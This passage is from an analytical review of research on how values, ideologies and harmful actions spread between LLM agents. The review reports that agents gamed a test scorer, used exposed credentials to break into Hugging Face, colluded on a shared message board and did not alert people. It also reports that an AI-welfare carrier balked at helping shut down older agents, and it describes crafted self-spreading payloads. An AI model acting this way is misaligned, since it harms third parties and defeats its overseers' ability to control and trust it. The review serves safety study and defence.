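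The distinction matters to anyone who relies on an agent to follow its instructions. Suppose the refund shop tells agent B to play a strict auditor, and B becomes lenient after a day of talking with friendly colleagues. If B has reverted to the model's usual leniency, isolating it from those colleagues will not help for long, and the shop needs firmer instructions or another model. If the colleagues persuaded B, the shop should look at what they said. The developer may even find it reassuring that the model returns to its usual values, provided those values are sound.

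### Where the studies disagree

The four studies measured different things, and each started counting from a different place.

| Setting | What stood for a value | What a change was measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | A rating of how acceptable an act is | One answer by the same model alone |
| Games | Yes-or-no answers about 12 traits | The same agent's answers before the game |
| Survey-based personas | A judge's reading of what the agent said | The agent's first two conversations |
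| Debate on subsidies | Six survey answers about one policy | The stance that the persona assigned |

Some of the conflict between these results comes from measuring change from different starting points. Atif and colleagues found drift in a few percent of agents, while 40 percent of claude-opus-5 agents left their assigned sides. But if Atif and colleagues had also measured from the assigned profile, they would have counted more than half of their agents as changed. Broad categories also hide movement. In the subsidy debate, 10 percent of gpt-5.6-sol agents left their side, but 23 percent moved by more than half a point on a scale two points long. Steadiness also varied by model, and gpt-4.1 was about as steady in the subsidy debate as Atif and colleagues' results would suggest.

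Discussion raised ratings of harm in one study and brought opposing camps together in another. These results are compatible too, because the subsidy debate had opposing camps from the start, whereas copies of one model that face a dilemma without personas start with similar views and can all move in the same direction.

Llama 3.3 70B shifted in a similar direction in two of the studies. Discussion made it more accepting of harm as a means, and games against default opponents raised its agreement that the ends justify the means by 10 points. But of the five models in *ValueFlow*, it was on average the least sensitive to peers' stated values. Its large shift in the games may therefore have come more from the competition, or from the other players' actions, than from any opinions they expressed.

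The results for Qwen2.5 are harder to reconcile. The 32-billion-parameter version became more willing to use harm as a means after discussing it, while the 72-billion version was less likely to agree that the ends justify the means after playing the games. The difference in size might explain this, but so might the subject of the conversations. In the dilemmas, the agents had to weigh reasons for harming someone. In the sample game with Qwen, all three players used their messages to promise cooperation, and then cooperated. If the subject of a conversation can shift a model's answers in either direction, a single score can't describe how stable its values are.

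## Whether an ideology survives being passed on by argument

The agents in those studies could persuade one another, but no persuaded agent was asked to persuade others in turn. Papadopoulos and colleagues use the term "mind viruses" for ideas that include such a request, and their study is the most direct test of whether these ideas can spread from agent to agent through open persuasion.

The experiments used ideological payloads, which are beliefs or goals such as the supremacy of AI over people, and action payloads, which are single acts such as running a program from an unknown source. Results for one kind do not carry over to the other. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI-supremacy ideology but not the action payloads. The figures on warnings come only from action payloads.

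A language model drafted the messages, then revised the ones that spread best in tests. They are therefore much more contagious than an ordinary remark between agents, so they are poor evidence of how often a contagious idea would arise by itself.

### Six agents and a coding project

In the first setting, six agents ran for 30 turns each. Five had ordinary instructions to work through the tasks of a software project. They shared files, and each had a private memory file. The sixth had the ideology in its system prompt and could only send messages, so any spread had to start with its messages. At the end, a judge model read the memory files and counted only clear advocacy as adoption.

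Of the four ideologies, the researchers classed concern for whales and concern for AI welfare as benign, and AI supremacy and the global dominance of one country as harmful. The global dominance ideology had separate versions for China, the United States and Germany. The benign ideologies spread more widely, taking hold in both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while the harmful ones generally took hold only in Gemini.

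In a comparison of six models, agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted AI supremacy, while agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Concern for AI welfare spread among agents on all the models except DeepSeek, which failed to write to its memory file.

The gap between benign and harmful ideas is more convincing because the benign ideas did better under scoring rules that seem stricter. An agent that only repeated what it had heard about whales scored 1 out of 3, and it had to add arguments or proposals of its own to score 3. For AI supremacy, writing text that spread the idea was enough for a 3.

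But the messages also differed in manner. The whale message asked its readers about their own work and invited them to join in. The AI-supremacy message ordered them to drop their assigned tasks and put pressure on any that refused. An agent could reject those orders without having much of a view on the idea behind them, and the experiment doesn't separate rejecting the orders from rejecting the idea.

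"Benign" is also a generous label for the AI-welfare idea. In the second setting, agents carrying that idea were asked for tips on shutting down an old fleet of agents and moving to a newer model. One replied that it was the wrong mind to give such advice because it had just read documents about the worth of minds like itself. A user who only wanted a smooth upgrade might not consider that reply harmless.

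In one version of the project, the first carrier could write to only one colleague, which then had to convince the other four. Adoption was low, mostly because the message stopped at that colleague. The researchers had selected the messages in the version where the carrier could write to every agent directly, so the selection had not favoured messages that survive retelling.

### What the converts did

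In one run with the whale message, Haiku agents first answered the carrier with reflections on their own code. The carrier then proposed a project on whale calls, and an agent that had started clean sent technical details of the calls to its colleagues. The agents wrote code for translating the calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but they had no email. Nothing dangerous happened, but the team had stopped doing its assigned job.

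Gemini agents that adopted the ideology of AI supremacy stopped working on their tasks. They wrote manifestos into shared files and altered a start-up file so that the message would persist. In one of 20 trials, an agent also sent a command to an internal address of the cloud service, apparently to plant the ideology there. Scripts to preserve and spread the ideology were much more common. None of these actions caused harm outside the experiment.

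Agents that had adopted one of the harmful ideologies often discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not, even when both agents in the discussion had started without the ideology. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe this behaviour as emergent, but the original messages already threatened agents that refused to join. The converts may have been repeating those threats to one another. If so, the discussions would still be a problem for the holdouts, but they would be weaker evidence that shared beliefs lead agents to conspire.

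### Ten hops with a fresh context each time

The second setting was a chain of meetings between pairs of agents. Each agent had its own isolated computer and ten turns. The software then erased the agent's context and left only its files, including SOUL.md, the editable part of its system prompt. The researchers put the ideology in the first agent's SOUL.md and ran several meetings in parallel. Agents that became carriers then met new agents, and the chain continued for up to ten hops.

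An agent counted as a carrier if its files held content that it was likely to pass on, even if the ideology was no longer intact. The researchers measured the ideology separately, with questions designed to draw it out and a judge that scored the answers from 0 to 2. In one question, a user asked for help arguing against a friend who considered China superior. An agent that scored 2 explained why the friend was right.

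The two measures diverged when the researchers tried the messages from the coding project in this chain. AI supremacy and German dominance did not reach even the first new agent, and the whale message lasted only a few hops. With the other three, the agents kept recruiting one another through all ten hops, but they scored low on the original ideology, and their scores tended to fall along the chain.

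In one chain, a message about the moral standing of AI became a custom of treating the next agent as real and no longer included a position on rights. A message about American dominance turned into a note that agents depend on Linux and a common type of processor. Late in the spread of AI supremacy, the agents carrying it described themselves as resourceful and direct, words from the default SOUL.md, and waited for people to give them goals.

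An ideology can spread to more agents at each hop while losing most of its content. Suppose each carrier meets three new agents and converts half of them, and each retelling keeps 80 percent of the ideology. Starting from one carrier, the number of new carriers grows by half at every hop and reaches about 58 at the tenth. Those carriers hold only about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰) of the original ideology, so a test of their values might barely detect it even though a count of carriers would show an outbreak.

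Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the fading. The new agents were often reluctant to overwrite their default instructions, so the ideology merged with text about being helpful. Agents that retold the message in their own words also tended to shorten it and make it more acceptable to themselves. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found something similar when models passed texts from one to the next. Biases too small to notice in one output can add up, and the text may move towards the kind of text the model tends to produce. The effect was stronger for a text's toxicity than for its length.

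This fading resembles how some personas gave way to the model's own view. If each retelling pulls a message towards what the model would have written anyway, an ideology would fade more the further it was from the model's own view.

### Argument opens the door, and copying keeps the text

The researchers then selected new messages in the chain itself, this time for keeping their ideology over two hops. Some kept most of it over ten hops, but many that did well over two lost it later. Some messages survived because they included a request that the new carrier copy at least part of the text word for word. Gemini often replaced its SOUL.md with the message. Haiku did this less readily, so the messages that worked on it spread in extra files, which were also copied exactly. No harmful ideology spread on Haiku in the chain.

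Exact copying prevents fading because the tenth agent reads the same words as the first, so whatever persuaded the first agent could also persuade the tenth. If each agent restates the message instead, the tenth reads a summary that has been restated nine times.

Argument could therefore get an agent to accept a text and agree to forward it, but did not reliably get the agent to understand the view well enough to restate it in other words. The phrase "spread by persuasion" suggests a larger role for argument than this. The messages spread much as a pamphlet does, which can reach many readers even if none of them could make its case. The agents' consent still mattered, because a copying request has no effect on an agent that ignores it.

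The evidence for this comes from the messages that happened to survive. A stronger test would pass on the same ideology with and without the request for exact copying and compare the scores at hop ten.

In principle, a good argument should survive retelling better than a bad one, because an agent that receives a proof with a missing step can work out that step. None of the four ideologies had this kind of support. Concern for AI welfare came closest, because the models were willing to discuss its philosophy at length, but one version of it was still reduced to a custom. The chain results don't show whether a value with strong reasons behind it could spread in the agents' own words.

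Dependence on copying also makes an ideology harder to spread unnoticed, because a text that appears word for word in hundreds of files is easy to search for. Rewording the text would hide it better, but it also makes the ideology fade.

### How many contacts an action needs

Four actions were tested as payloads in the same chain: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, altering a programming tool so that it marked every saved file, deleting a user's personal files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. The messages presented the action as useful and asked agents to copy the text exactly.

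All four spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the share of targets converted stayed about level. Agents that took up the message did not always carry out the act, because some read the installation script before deciding whether to run it. An attempt to make agents reveal secrets never spread on Haiku, though it had some success on Gemini.

How well a carrier spread the content depended heavily on where it had stored it.

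| Where the carrier kept the content | Share of carriers | Target converted | Carrier failed to pass it on | Target did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, part of the system prompt | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The average chance of converting a target is therefore

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

A carrier that meets k new agents converts about 0.5k of them. As in the epidemic equation, the number of carriers grows only if each carrier makes more than one convert, so k has to be above two. With three contacts per carrier, each hop produces 1.5 times as many carriers as the one before. With an average of 1.5 contacts, each carrier makes 0.75 converts, and an outbreak that starts with one agent ends with about four carriers in total.

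The rate for other files was low mostly because many carriers never mentioned the content. Those that did converted about 55 percent of targets, compared with 71 percent for carriers that had it in SOUL.md. An agent reads its system prompt every time it starts, but it may skim or dismiss an ordinary note.

Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions could limit the spread without depending on their judgement. Every carrier would then have to rely on other files. At a 17 percent chance of transmission per meeting, each carrier would need about six contacts, instead of two, for the number of carriers to grow. This estimate assumes that all carriers would behave like the 12 percent who used other files, and some messages might adapt.

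The 50 percent figure comes from action payloads and from agents with little else to do. The researchers do not give the same breakdown for ideologies. If an ideology spread at the same rate but lost its content at one hop in five, its intact form would need 2.5 contacts per carrier to keep spreading.

Models also differed greatly in how susceptible they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the message in its own SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was otherwise blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku, so capability alone does not explain resistance.

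GPT-5.4's two results differ in more than the type of payload. The researchers tested the ideology in a team with work to do, using a message they had selected on Gemini. They tested the actions in meetings between idle agents, using messages selected on Haiku. GPT-5.4 also took up concern for AI welfare. It may be better at recognising an openly hostile ideology than a harmful task that looks like routine maintenance, but the experiments weren't designed to test that.

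### Warnings, tasks and a crowded feed

The most effective protection was a single paragraph at the end of SOUL.md. It warned that some agents carried ideas that promote their own spread, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea. With this warning, the action payloads almost stopped spreading.

The warning also worked against new messages that the researchers selected to get past it. They tested more than 150 messages over 15 rounds, and none spread beyond one hop. The best reached a first new agent about 5 percent of the time. A few targets agreed to perform the act but then refused to pass it on. This test used only Haiku, so it does not show whether the warning would work as well on a model that is easier to persuade.

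In many cases the warned agent reasoned with the carrier and persuaded it to rewrite its SOUL.md and drop the content. The warned agent had an advantage over the peers in earlier experiments, because the warning paragraph told it what to look for and asked it to help stop the spread.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, show that general resistance can block true claims as well as false ones. They told small models how many of ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured how likely each model was to accept it too. Agents with a highly sceptical persona never accepted the forecast, even when it was plausible and all ten peers had accepted it.

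A warning about requests to pass something on is narrower than that, and should leave an agent free to learn from its peers. But if the manager of the refund shop told agent B to watch for a new kind of fraud and let the others know, a warned B might wrongly refuse. The warning also doesn't help against a view that spreads without such a request. Agent A's preference for speed would look suspicious only because A added a request to pass it on.

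Timing may also matter. In simulated groups of 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a belief outlasted the permanent believers who had established it, much as De Marzo and colleagues found with stubborn agents. Starting a belief took more pressure than keeping it, and the gap was largest when the forecast was implausible. But Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents saw only how many others believed and heard no reasons, which may be why the carriers in the chain were easier to bring back.

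Giving agents work to do also reduced the spread of action payloads, mainly by distracting them. A carrier would find its unfinished project files and start on the next task instead of recruiting. Agents with a blank SOUL.md were easier to convert than those with the default one. A strong personality did not protect agents. For example, one playing a pirate adopted the installation message in character.

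Agents were also more suspicious when the prompt said they were meeting through a social network. To test that setting properly, the researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and filled it with posts by six agents. A clean agent then read a feed with the message near the top. If it took up the content, the software erased its context and let it post, and the next agent was exposed to that post.

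No message that relied on persuasion alone infected an agent at the second hop, even after long searches, with blank instructions and a harmless act as the payload. Some first posts did convert their reader, but the reader's own post mixed the message with the philosophical themes of the rest of the feed, which diluted it too much to convert the next agent. Only a partly mechanical version got further. It used an installation script instead of persuasion to overwrite the agent's SOUL.md, and the agent's post then converted about 60 percent of new readers on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5 percent on GPT-5.4.

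These failures involved actions, and the researchers did not repeat the test with ideologies. The imitation also made spread harder in one way, because a returning agent often recognised the same few names and may have seen no point in recruiting them again.

### A style that keeps coming back

Many of the selected messages have the same odd style, whatever their subject. They mention resonance and echoes, describe agents as nodes in a network, use invented technical language, and dwell on consciousness and on surviving the loss of memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a "viral persona" and point to a similar one in the self-spreading personas described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025).

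This style came mostly from the model that wrote the messages, rather than from selection for messages that spread. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 99 percent of the winning messages and 96 percent of the first drafts, while resonance appeared in 22 percent of the winners and 29 percent of the drafts. When the researchers removed hints of persistence from their request, the share of drafts with the consciousness theme fell to 53 percent. Most other models they tried wrote in the same style, but Llama 3.3 rarely did.

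The style still seems to help somewhat, since versions without it usually spread less, particularly for harmful ideologies. The American-dominance message was an exception in the chain, where it spread better without the style. A rewrite that kept some of the themes also spread less than the original, so part of the drop comes from rewriting a message that already worked. For action payloads, the themes mostly made little difference.

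The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside two open models that distinguished themed messages from plain ones. Strengthening that pattern made the models contact another agent more often. This fits the idea that models associate the style with sharing. But the themed messages may also have urged sharing more strongly than the plain ones, and the pattern could reflect that.

A filter for this style would catch many of the messages in the study, but it might miss most of those written by a person or by a model like Llama.

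### A small risk or a short search

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but limited threat. Their messages took effort to find and often failed on other models. An attacker who controls one agent in a coding team can often reach the shared computer directly, without converting the other agents. On a social network, ordinary spam may reach more agents than a message that has to persuade each one. Adding the warning also takes almost no effort.

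These results could also be read as a lower bound, because a better search would find more effective messages. The study offers some support for this. The main search found no file-deleting message that spread on Haiku, but a coding agent that ran the tests and read the transcripts itself did find one. In a separate run of 20 hops, the messages changed slightly as agents passed them on, and for two of the four payloads some altered versions converted more agents than the original. That run was artificial because the software removed every file except SOUL.md between hops.

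Real agents might also meet harmful content in a more persuasive form than a stranger's message. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 ordinary tasks and found harmful actions in 0 to 5 percent of cases, depending on the model setup. When agents inherited a harmful course of action as work already under way, they continued it in 40 to 95 percent of cases, 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when a user asked for the same harm directly. The agents received no argument, so a test of persuasion would miss this weakness. However, the researchers had forged the unfinished work and did not show it passing from one agent to another.

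Anderson suggests that the risk in this study may be low partly because it is hard to invent in a laboratory the ideas that would really catch on among agents. He also thinks it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones after accounting for how often agents try to spread them.

*Personality self-replicators* (2026) raises a related worry: agents like those built on OpenClaw are defined by a few text files, so they could copy themselves much more easily than a model could, and evolution could then quickly make the problem worse. This argument is speculative, and it concerns copying agents more than changing their minds.

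The measured rates are a lower bound on how contagious messages could be for these agents in this setting, because a better search could only find more contagious ones. But the chain made spread easier than it would often be in practice, since the agents were idle, already had a partner, had ten turns to talk and could rewrite their system prompts. In a setting more like a social network, persuasion failed at the second hop. The measured rates could therefore underestimate or overestimate spread among agents at work.

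When agents carry a warning, I would not expect a better search to change the results much for ideologies that openly ask their carriers to recruit, because the request makes them easy to recognize. The case for treating the results as a lower bound is stronger for views that agents repeat because they find them useful or agreeable. The researchers acknowledge that their search was unlikely to produce such messages, and the warning gives an agent no reason to notice them.

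## What has happened among agents in use

Those rates come from experiments in which researchers planted ideas among agents they had set up for the purpose. There is less evidence from other settings. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not find a very successful mind virus on Moltbook, the real social network they had imitated. The best-documented case of agents influencing one another outside such experiments is a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

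The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that they operated under reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. But nobody had planted an idea among these agents, and OpenAI had not intended them to communicate.

### A message board that nobody planned

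OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

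In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not allow a break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. But they all fetched software from the same store, and some that were stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave messages there.

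On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part. Most were trying to get a passing score on a task they could not do, and they formed teams to find ways to deceive the automatic scorer. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next morning it found a way into the company's systems, where the agents were seeking records showing how the scorer worked.

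About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent took part. The attack died down because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably when an external process ended them, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Participation rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. A single post could reach hundreds of agents at once, whereas in *Agent Smith* a carrier could reach only one other agent at a time, so the number of carriers grew slowly at first. The rapid rise began when one agent confirmed the way in and another posted a working copy, so the agents may have been responding more to news of a success than to the growing number of participants.

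### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Each agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
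| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

So at most 46 agents gave a reason that referred to other agents. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that assigned the labels, had also run some of the agents on the board. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The remaining agents may still have been following their peers. The suggestion that Hugging Face held useful clues had circulated on the board, so an agent that mentioned only the scorer could have taken that reason from another agent's post. A count of agents that mention their peers would miss any agent persuaded by a peer's stated reason in this way.

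The clearest sign of conformity is the reasoning of one agent, which recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many others also recognised that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Their peers may have changed what these agents were willing to do without changing what they thought of the attack.

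### Errors that lasted and errors that did not

Within hours, the agents found a shortcut to the correct answers for their tasks. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

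The agent that started the board passed this belief to a successor, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The successor accepted it and began assigning work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to it.

This false belief could have spread from one agent to hundreds, but agents could also have picked it up from the published paper on ExploitGym, which many of them discussed, or from their instructions, where they were told that other approaches would fail. The board probably reinforced the belief, though the agents might have held it without the board.

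They did correct some other mistakes. When their computers kept restarting, one agent blamed a lack of memory. Others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the theory lost support. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and its peers quickly showed that the prediction was wrong.

The agents could observe restarts, but the scorer ran only after an agent had finished its task and shut down. This fits the debate experiments, where correction worked best when agents could check claims against something outside the conversation. Even so, an agent later predicted another wave and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time.

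### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so coordinating agents recruited volunteers. One recruit agreed at first, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the recruit had already spoiled its own chances by seeing the answer and that the result could save hundreds of others.

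The recruit noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, weighed that against fairness and the value to the group, and concluded, "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it went ahead.

This is better evidence of influence than the 90 percent participation rate, because the transcript records the agent's reluctance, the argument it received and its change of course. It also shows influence by two routes, since the agent first deferred to a coordinator and later gave in to an argument. That argument relied on the group's false belief about the scorer. OpenAI did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so the recruit would not have lost its score for having seen the answer.

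Recruiters mainly looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose, so these cases do not show how easily an average agent would give in. Some agents refused to take the risk. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own experiment shortly before finishing because it judged the danger to its task too great.

### Agents that refused or objected

At least one agent declined to take part because it judged another agent's uploads to Hugging Face to be malicious. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) quotes a similar refusal from OpenAI's own account, in which an agent saw others breaking into Hugging Face and concluded "clearly unethical. We won't." A different agent decided not to delete or restart any of the company's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

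One objection changed another agent's behaviour. An agent had found an email account on a hacked system and was considering using it to ask a researcher for access to private data. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first complied. The vetoing agent went by the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so it was objecting to one tactic, not to the attack as a whole.

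The habit of asking the board could also make agents less careful. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another had credentials for a different company's service and reasoned that it could test what they gave access to because nobody on the board had forbidden it.

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which went on to do it. Some considered it outside their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. An agent that noticed a private key in the logs asked for urgent containment, but it did so on the board where the attack was being organised.

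Anderson wrote on the day the two reports appeared that he saw no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. The investigation supports his claim that no agent tried to report it. It also found refusals and a successful veto, but gives no example of an agent trying to stop the whole attack.

Agents can oppose one another. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert a shared project into. The agents tried to shut one another down and resorted to sabotage. In July, the agents on the board were all trying to get a passing score, so an agent that accepted that aim had little reason to oppose the others.

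### Four explanations

Influence between agents explains the reluctant recruit and the veto well. It explains less of the overall pattern, because the agents had much in common besides the messages they read.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on a single internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model given the same kind of impossible task may well arrive at the same plan independently. The agent that started the large board did not know that another agent had started a smaller one about five hours earlier in the same set of tests. In May, during training, an agent looking for a missing file had already used a Hugging Face credential it found exposed online, and OpenAI's account does not mention any encouragement from other agents.

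A minor habit on the board shows that independent invention and copying can occur together. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent came up with the same idea, apparently by itself. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came later, when an agent inspected a peer's new mailbox and set up one like it within minutes. An observer who saw only the growing number of mailboxes could not have told which agents had copied.

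Training may explain why the agents were so ready to cooperate. OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. Some of that training happened while agents had access to an earlier unintended message board, which began in May with a request for a missing file. OpenAI erased that board on 6 July, and agents built a new one within two days. If the erasure was complete, they can't have got the idea by reading the old messages, but the model could have learned the habit in training.

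Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks subagent training, in which a model learns to carry out tasks that a coordinating agent gives it, played an important role in making the agents defer to one another. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar suggestion from an OpenAI researcher but did not investigate it. The agents' first reactions to the board support this explanation, since many were delighted to find other agents and offered help before anyone had tried to persuade them.

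Agents from another developer have also coordinated without permission. In the summer of 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson's summary, copies of the model coordinated across test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. This is evidence against any explanation specific to OpenAI's research model. But Anthropic may well use subagent training too, and Anderson says that confirming this would help establish where the behaviour comes from. Coordination alone does not show that any agent's values changed.

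The remaining explanation is self-selection. Agents usually came across the board while looking for a way to cheat, so those on it were already willing to break some rules. Anderson thinks this may have made them more open to influence, since their peers' behaviour helped to justify what they were already doing.

Self-selection alone could produce a high participation rate. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, of which 1,200 would attack any target that looked useful, and only those 1,200 searched hard enough to find the board. Almost every agent on the board would then join an attack without any agent having persuaded another. The real agents probably varied more than this, as the refusals suggest, but the example shows why the 90 percent participation rate cannot measure persuasion.

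Under several of these explanations, if one copy of a model begins to misbehave in a given situation, other copies are likely to do the same, whether they receive messages from the first copy or only encounter the same situation. Anderson therefore argues that the system that monitors a group of agents should run on a different model, preferably one from a different family.

### How to tell the explanations apart

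OpenAI selected the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues by searching for signs of the board or the attack, so the investigators had no proper comparison group of agents that never found the board. Such agents must exist, because if 20,000 agents were spread evenly over the tasks, 6,000 to 8,000 would have had an impossible task, several times the number that used the board. If many of them attacked outside companies on their own, the board would matter less than it seems to. If hardly any did, either influence or self-selection would be more likely.

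Experiments could go further by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible main cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence between agents | Rerun an agent from the moment it finds the board, with its peers' messages removed | It no longer joins |
| The same model in the same situation | Give separate copies the same impossible task and no board | They attack similar targets anyway |
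| Training to work for other agents | Show the same messages to a version without that training | It ignores the assignments |
| Self-selection | Show the board to agents chosen at random, including some with solvable tasks | Few of them join |

Without the messages, an agent would lose both technical help and evidence of what other agents were doing. It might then stay out of the attack only because it no longer knew how to join. A better test would keep the technical information and remove only the signs that others had used it, so that if the agent still joined, conformity could not be the reason.

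Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol and to 122 transcripts of Sol agents that had used the board, so they could rerun Sol, but it might react differently from a model trained to be unusually persistent.

Researchers working with AISI are preparing a broader test of whether an agent continues misaligned behaviour that it inherits through messages, memory files, shared code or summaries of earlier work. The test could show how readily current models adopt another agent's bad behaviour, but not what caused this attack.

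### Whether the ideas evolved

Chassang sees the incident as an early case of cultural evolution. He lists three conditions for evolution among agents: they affect one another through their decisions, the texts that guide them change, and success lets them spread the changed texts. In his view, memes spread through the board. "Meme" is the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for an idea that passes from mind to mind and competes to be copied. The investigators' accounts do not suggest that any agent copied itself.

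His own simulations show why such competition could work against good values. In them, agents run 100 farms that brew beer. Each agent follows a short list of written principles, decides how much beer to give humans and uses the rest to expand. After each round, the agents revise their principles. A generous farm expands more slowly, so its principles tend to disappear from the population.

Refusing to trade with selfish farms slows this down but does not prevent it. Chassang gives a simplified version with only two kinds of farm. Enforcers give away a share s of their beer and trade only with one another, while selfish farms give nothing. If farms change type very rarely, a population of N farms spends a fraction

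(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

of its time with enforcers in control. With ten farms and half of the beer going to humans, that is about 0.2 percent. A few enforcers among many selfish farms are doubly handicapped, because they have hardly anyone to trade with and still give away half of what they make.

Enforcers do better if they relax their rules when generosity in the population is low. In the full simulation, agents that did this gave humans 33 percent of their beer, compared with 27 percent for the strictest enforcers. Their generosity still declined over time.

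The incident meets Chassang's first two conditions, and useful techniques did spread on the board. At least four agents discovered one technique separately, but it became popular only after one of them posted it with ready-made code. This looks like selection for ideas that are easy to copy, although Wijk and colleagues warn that the times they reconstructed could put the discoveries in the wrong order. It also looks like agents deliberately choosing good tools, which does not require evolution. To show that values evolved, researchers would have to check whether the agents' judgements about acceptable conduct changed as messages accumulated, and whether more permissive judgements were copied more often.

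Anderson also predicts that groups formed around requests for help will tend to have ambitious goals, because agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help. He expects the most persistent groups to survive attempts to remove them. He considers the evidence from July mixed, because the group stayed focused on its test scores. But he notes that agents rebuilt their board after OpenAI had cleared it without detecting it, which he treats as a sign of persistence. According to OpenAI's report, however, some of its staff had noticed the message-board activity in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood its significance.

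The board may also have favoured participation without any agent's values changing. Agents that joined the attack had results to post, while those that declined could leave without posting. If 100 agents considered a plan and 30 quietly rejected it, a newcomer might find 70 agents working on it and no sign that anyone had objected.
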